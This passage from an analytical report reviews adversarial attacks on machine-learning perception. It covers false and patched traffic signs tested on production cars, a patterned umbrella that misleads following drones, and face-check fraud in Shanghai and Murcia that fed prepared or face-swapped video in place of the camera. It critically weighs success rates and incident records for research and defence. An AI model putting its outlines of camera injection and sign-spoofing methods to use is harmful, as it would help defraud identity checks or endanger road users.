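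Ma and colleagues tested posters 60 centimetres wide outdoors, using a camera like those in a self-driving system. The pictures worked in 83.3% of frames overall. The false stop sign's success rate fell to 47.8% at night, while the false 5 km/h sign's rate stayed above 96% in all conditions. The researchers then drove two production cars past the posters ten times for each arrangement, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory, as Wang and colleagues recommend. The car's display showed the false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of the runs.

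This agrees with the prediction that making a car detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one, but it does not test the prediction, because the 5 km/h picture worked in nearly every frame and would have fooled the cars even if they had no memory of earlier frames. Memory would matter more for the false stop sign at night. If the attack had a 47.8% chance of success at each of five independent moments, a car would register the sign in about 96% of approaches, but Ma and colleagues did not try this on the cars.

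It is also unclear how much of the 97% depends on the optimisation. The detectors relied heavily on shape and colour, whereas people relied on the writing. When Ma and colleagues removed the text from a stop sign picture in simulation, the detector still recognised it 82% of the time, but only 19% of people did. Success on YOLO v5 fell below 1% without the part of the method that optimises for the detector, but they do not report a similar comparison for the car tests. A car might therefore also have accepted an ordinary picture with the right outline and colours.

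In a survey of 121 people about the pictures, 21% thought they saw a real sign, and 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. Earlier pixel-based attacks scored 12% and 14% on the second question, so the new pictures were less conspicuous, but most people still found them odd.

In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) tried to make cars miss or misread real signs by using patches that match the sign's colour by day and reflect headlights back at night. The attack succeeded at least 60% of the time on a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan E-Note, compared with at least 93.4% in simulation at 35 metres. Because the patches need headlights to work, the researchers propose polarising filters on the headlights and the camera, which stopped at least 75% of the attacks on stop and speed limit signs.

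| Study | Cars | Intended error | How the researchers chose the patterns | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morgulis and colleagues | 1 | Wrong speed limit | Best of about 1,500, after screening | About 40% of printed signs |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Hidden sign | Three published attacks, two versions for each sign | 6.67% of runs |
| Tsuruoka and colleagues | 2 | Missed or misread sign at night | Optimised in simulation | At least 60% |
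| Ma and colleagues | 2 | False sign | Generated to fool YOLO v5 | 97% of runs |

The researchers used different cars, tried to cause different errors and chose their patterns in different ways, so the figures do not show that cars became more vulnerable between 2019 and 2025. The three recent studies share a senior researcher, Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, and build on one another's methods. A test by an unconnected group would therefore add more evidence than a fourth test by the same group.

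### From a wrong label to a wrong movement

Most of these tests checked only the car's display or its internal messages. A false speed limit on the dashboard may have no effect if the driver ignores it, but a car that adjusts its own speed might brake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects and still had no effect on the complete driving system. Tracking, planning and control come after the detector, and any of them can prevent a detection error from affecting how the car drives.

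Ma and colleagues tested this step in a driving simulator. Their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older attacks never did. The researchers concluded that the older attacks failed because they misled the detector only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision. A single false detection may therefore put a stop sign on the display without stopping the car. Late detection may matter less for speed limits, because Wang and colleagues found that cars display a new limit only after passing the sign.

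Drones that follow a person offer a more direct test, because anyone can measure how they move in response. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked three consumer drones with an umbrella printed with a pattern. Such a drone typically draws a box around the person and flies to keep the box the same size. The pattern makes the tracking model shrink the box to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flies closer, as if the person had moved away.

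The researchers first built their own drone system and designed umbrellas with full knowledge of its tracking models. The best designs reduced the distance to half a metre in every trial, although for safety an experimenter carried the drone by hand and followed the tracker's output. They then made ten real flights with each commercial product.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
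| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

Only one umbrella fooled the commercial drones. Its pattern happened to resemble a standing person, and it was not one of the best designs from the first experiment. The more elaborate patterns had pulled the researchers' own drone all the way in, but they transferred poorly even between research models, with an average score of 4.0% compared with 13.1% for the simpler designs. As with the traffic signs, success on a known model did not predict which attack would work on a product.

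There is less evidence on commercial face recognition. Fitzsimmons and Czajka's interference experiment included one commercial program, VeriLook, but they ran it on recorded video and did not test a complete door lock or border gate.

### Explaining a failure from outside

The main advantage of a product test over the laboratory experiments is that it includes every stage between the scene and the output, even those the tester does not know about. But a tester who sees only the output cannot tell which stage caused it.

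Wang and colleagues could not explain why C2's stop sign recognition failed so reliably. They suggest that the manufacturer may have made it less sensitive to avoid false alarms, or that the car may use an older type of model. The results fit both explanations, which would require different repairs. Morgulis and colleagues could not find out why their car's system froze. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack a check that the Mini 4 Pro performs, but the Mini's greater starting distance could also explain why it never crashed.

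A test can sometimes rule out an explanation for a product's behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' study, the signs stood on a roof where no map would record them, so the cars cannot have recognised the altered signs by looking them up on a map. A simple experiment with a parked car and a sign also revealed spatial memorisation, without any access to the software. Similar experiments could show, for example, whether a later sign replaces one already in memory, which would determine how long a misread speed limit lasts. Wang and colleagues leave this question open.

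The results also apply only to the versions tested. If a manufacturer changes the model, the camera or the rules for displaying a sign, that may change whether an attack works. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to all four manufacturers and agreed not to identify the cars, and Ma and colleagues also conceal the brands. This protects drivers while a fault remains, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the test on the same model of car after an update.

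## Attacks recorded outside research

Criminals can use whichever attack is easiest, unlike researchers testing a product, who choose the attack they want to study. One of the best-documented cases of criminals tampering with a camera's data is a tax fraud by a group in Shanghai. The reports mention no computed perturbation, and the group did not need to break into anyone else's camera.

### A phone whose camera never started

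The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* relays what prosecutors and a suspect told the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a Chinese newspaper. Two people named Wu and Zhou had to pass the face check on a government-run identity platform so that their shell company could issue fake tax invoices. The group bought personal data and high-definition portraits on an online black market, then used an app to turn the portraits into videos of faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. These movements are supposed to prove that a live person is in front of the camera.

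The suspect said, "We used a special mobile phone to hijack its camera." When the platform asked for a picture, the phone supplied the finished video without starting the camera.

The group had complete write access because it ran the face check on its own phone. It did not need read access, since the video entirely replaced the camera's picture, and nothing in the reports suggests that it knew the recognition model's internals. Timing mattered only because the face had to make the movements that the check required. *TrISec* raises the question of how an attacker reaches the data acquisition block, which is hard when somebody else owns the sensor. A dishonest applicant in a remote identity check has this access from the start because the sensor is the applicant's own.

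As with the altered CT scans, even a perfect face-matching model would have been deceived, because the videos showed the right person's face. The check for a live person did fail, and a better one might have noticed that the movements were artificial. But even a better check would not stop a genuine recording of the victim if the platform cannot tell stored video from live video. Signing frames inside the camera would help the platform tell them apart, provided that the phone's owner cannot sign false frames.

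Yuan (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, reports a briefing where prosecutors from Shanghai's Hongkou District described what appears to be the same case. The group had also helped other people get past face checks in apps for payments, security and everyday purchases. The authorities held those involved criminally liable for violating citizens' personal information. A search of court records for attacks on machine learning could easily miss a case filed under that offence.

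*多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022), an investigation by the news agency Xinhua, describes a group that made moving-face videos, which other criminals used to register phone cards. Police in Hefei broke up the group in April 2021. One suspect said the videos sold for 2 to 10 yuan each, or about 1.50 US dollars at most. At that price, buyers had little reason to pay an expert to compute a perturbation.

### How later accounts changed the case

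The Shanghai fraud has become a standard example of an attack on AI, but some summaries are wrong about the money. The South China Morning Post puts the value of the fake invoices at 500 million yuan (76.2 million dollars) and says only that the group earned "millions of yuan". Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* cites that article but reports the invoices' value as money the pair "netted". AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, states that they collected 77 million dollars. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, reports losses of the same amount.

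Biometric Update also suggests that the criminals hijacked the phones of people who were trying to identify themselves. That would be much harder, because it requires access to strangers' phones. But the suspect described a specially prepared phone, which is consistent with the account in MITRE's *Case Studies Page* that the attackers bought the phones themselves. MITRE's entry gives no source, so the prosecutors' statements are better evidence.

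AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", and MITRE's fact sheet calls it an "adversarial attack". A reader who counts cases by these labels could mistake the fraud for evidence that criminals use perturbations.

### Showing a fake to the camera, or bypassing it

In the field of identity checks, a presentation attack means showing the camera a fake, such as a mask or a printed portrait. An injection attack means bypassing the camera and sending false data to the system directly. In this report's terms, the first is physical and the second is digital. An injection attack is different from signal injection, in which the sensor itself produces the false reading.

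Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* says that false data can enter before the app, inside it, or on the way from the app to the software that compares faces. It quotes a specialist, Allgrove, who thinks bypassing the camera is probably slightly harder at first but easier to repeat on a large scale. That seems plausible, since software can load another face in moments, while somebody has to make each new mask and hold it up.

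A case from Murcia, Spain, combines a physical attack with a digital one. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, police accuse a man of making 38 attempts, using the identities of more than 30 real people, to obtain electronic signature certificates that he could use for fraud. He appeared in the provider's verification videos himself, holding a forged identity card that he lit with coloured bulbs to imitate security features. Software meanwhile changed his face on screen to match the photograph on the card.

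The criminals in Shanghai could prepare their video in advance. The man in Murcia had to react during a live call, so his software had to read, alter and pass on each frame in time. Modern face-swapping software evidently keeps up most of the time, but his eventually fell behind. The false face disappeared for about a second, and the provider's security staff saw his real one.

It is unclear whether the method worked. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) notes that police have not disclosed how many of the 38 attempts succeeded. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, nevertheless classifies the case as "realized harm". The monitor labels its summary as AI-generated.

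### Counts from companies and from the police

The largest figures for attacks on identity checks come from companies that sell protection against them. Entrust claims that attacks bypassing the camera have grown by roughly 40% a year and are now the main way to get deepfakes into face checks. iProov (2026) reports a 720% spike in attacks in Southeast Asia during 2025. The Paypers' *iProov's 2026 Threat Intelligence Report flags surge in AI-driven identity attacks* places that spike in the third quarter.

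Growth rates are hard to interpret without the starting number of attacks. A 720% increase could be from 5 attacks to 41, or from 5,000 to 41,000. A company's count can also rise because it gains customers or detects more of the attempts. The figures are reasonable evidence that these companies see such attacks regularly, but they do not show how many attacks succeed or what share of all identity fraud they account for.

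In its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026*, Europol expects criminals to keep looking for technical ways around face, fingerprint and iris checks, but considers social engineering (tricking people into helping) and human error the weakest links. It also describes a network, broken up in October 2025, that rented out phone numbers registered to people in over 80 countries. Customers used the numbers to create more than 49 million online accounts, a method that doesn't require deceiving a camera.

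Europol's previous annual report came closer to describing optimised attacks. It warned that criminals could use "adversarial learning" to create fake digital fingerprints that get past security checks, according to Biometric Update's *Europol IOCTA cybercrime report reveals growing use of AI models*. A digital fingerprint often means the identifying features of a device or browser rather than a finger, so the warning is weak evidence about attacks on sensors.

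### Whether real attackers compute perturbations

In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft an adversarial example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that looks for intruders in network traffic. It argues that outsiders do not have the model's gradients and cannot normally query it, and that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

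Both papers study network traffic, not cameras. The second also uses the absence of gradient attacks to support its own proposal to do without resource-intensive defences. Still, the reasons it gives for that absence apply at least as strongly to a car. An attacker can get answers to very few queries from a driver's dashboard, as the researchers who tested commercial cars found.

Even if no attacker computes gradients, some may still use other forms of optimisation to search for a model's weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers could make random changes to a file, see which ones lower the detector's score and build on those. This takes more attempts than following a gradient but requires no access to the model's internals.

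Trial and error suits attackers who can submit many files and quickly see the results. An attacker who wants to mislead other people's cars has to put up a sign, wait for a car to pass and guess how it reacted. They could buy the same model of car and practise on it, as the researchers did, but that costs far more than a 10-yuan video.

Real attackers were behind only three of the eleven cases in MITRE's early case list, and researchers or companies' own test teams were behind the other eight. One of the three is the camera fraud. In another, a group of users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. In the third, an unknown person used an automatic tool to alter a ransomware program and uploaded the mutated copies, many of which no longer ran, to a virus-sharing service. None of the three attacks involved altering an object in front of a camera.

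One of the eight tests shows how the word "physical" can mislead. MITRE's own team used expectation over transformation to design a patch that would fool a commercial face identification service, then submitted it through the service's programming interface. The entry does not make clear whether a camera ever photographed the patch.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE's collection, and raises similar doubts. Some of the attacks would not achieve a real attacker's goal. In others, academics attacked a working product without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to attack it.

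More recent additions also include tests. In December 2025, iProov (2025) announced that MITRE had published an attack in which iProov's own team used face-swapped video to pass mobile identity checks. According to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025), the team did this in a test environment, so the case is useful evidence that the method can work but does not document a crime.

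### Altered military objects

Armed forces have a stronger motive than most criminals to alter objects that an automated system might recognise, and little reason to publish the results. If an air force laid tyres across the wings of its parked aircraft, satellite photographs could show the tyres, but not whether they were meant to absorb a drone's blast or to confuse its guidance software.

An official's explanation for putting tyres on aircraft would be evidence of intent. Demonstrating an effect would require showing that a particular recognition system missed the covered aircraft but would have detected them without the tyres. A missile missing its target is not enough to show this, because its navigation may have failed or been jammed. The tyres could also work as ordinary camouflage by hiding the outline of the wings, without anyone having optimised their positions against a model.

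### What incident records leave out

An attack enters a public record only if somebody notices it, recognises the cause and reports it. If a sticker makes a car miss a speed limit, the driver may assume the car made an ordinary mistake. MITRE warned in its early list that companies' machine-learning systems often have "little to no logging and alerting". Bitton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that security staff lacked the tools to detect and analyse attacks on these systems.

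Companies may also keep attacks secret. MITRE's early list asked contributors to confirm that they had permission to share an incident, so an attack that the victim wanted to hide would not qualify. MITRE's collection depends on such contributions, and Trend Micro, a security company with a case in it, reported that only 31 had been accepted since 2020. MITRE (2026) has since introduced new ways to submit cases, so a sudden rise in entries could reflect easier reporting rather than more attacks.

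A simple calculation shows how little an empty record can prove. If each attack independently has a probability $p$ of reaching the record, the chance that $N$ attacks leave no trace is

$$(1 - p)^N.$$

If each attack independently had a 1% chance of being reported ($p = 0.01$), 300 attacks would all go unreported about 5% of the time. An absence of reports would then be fairly good evidence against thousands of attacks, but very weak evidence against a few dozen.

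The value of $p$ also differs between kinds of attack. Identity fraud leaves false accounts, payments and victims who complain, and the deceived company has a financial reason to investigate, whereas a misread road sign may leave no evidence. The record therefore probably overstates how common false video is compared with altered signs, by an unknown amount.

Prices are less affected by whether the police discover an attack, because sellers have to attract customers either way. Face videos priced at 2 to 10 yuan suggest that replacing the camera's picture worked often enough in 2021 for people to keep buying them. A price list for adversarial road signs would be comparable evidence for physical attacks.
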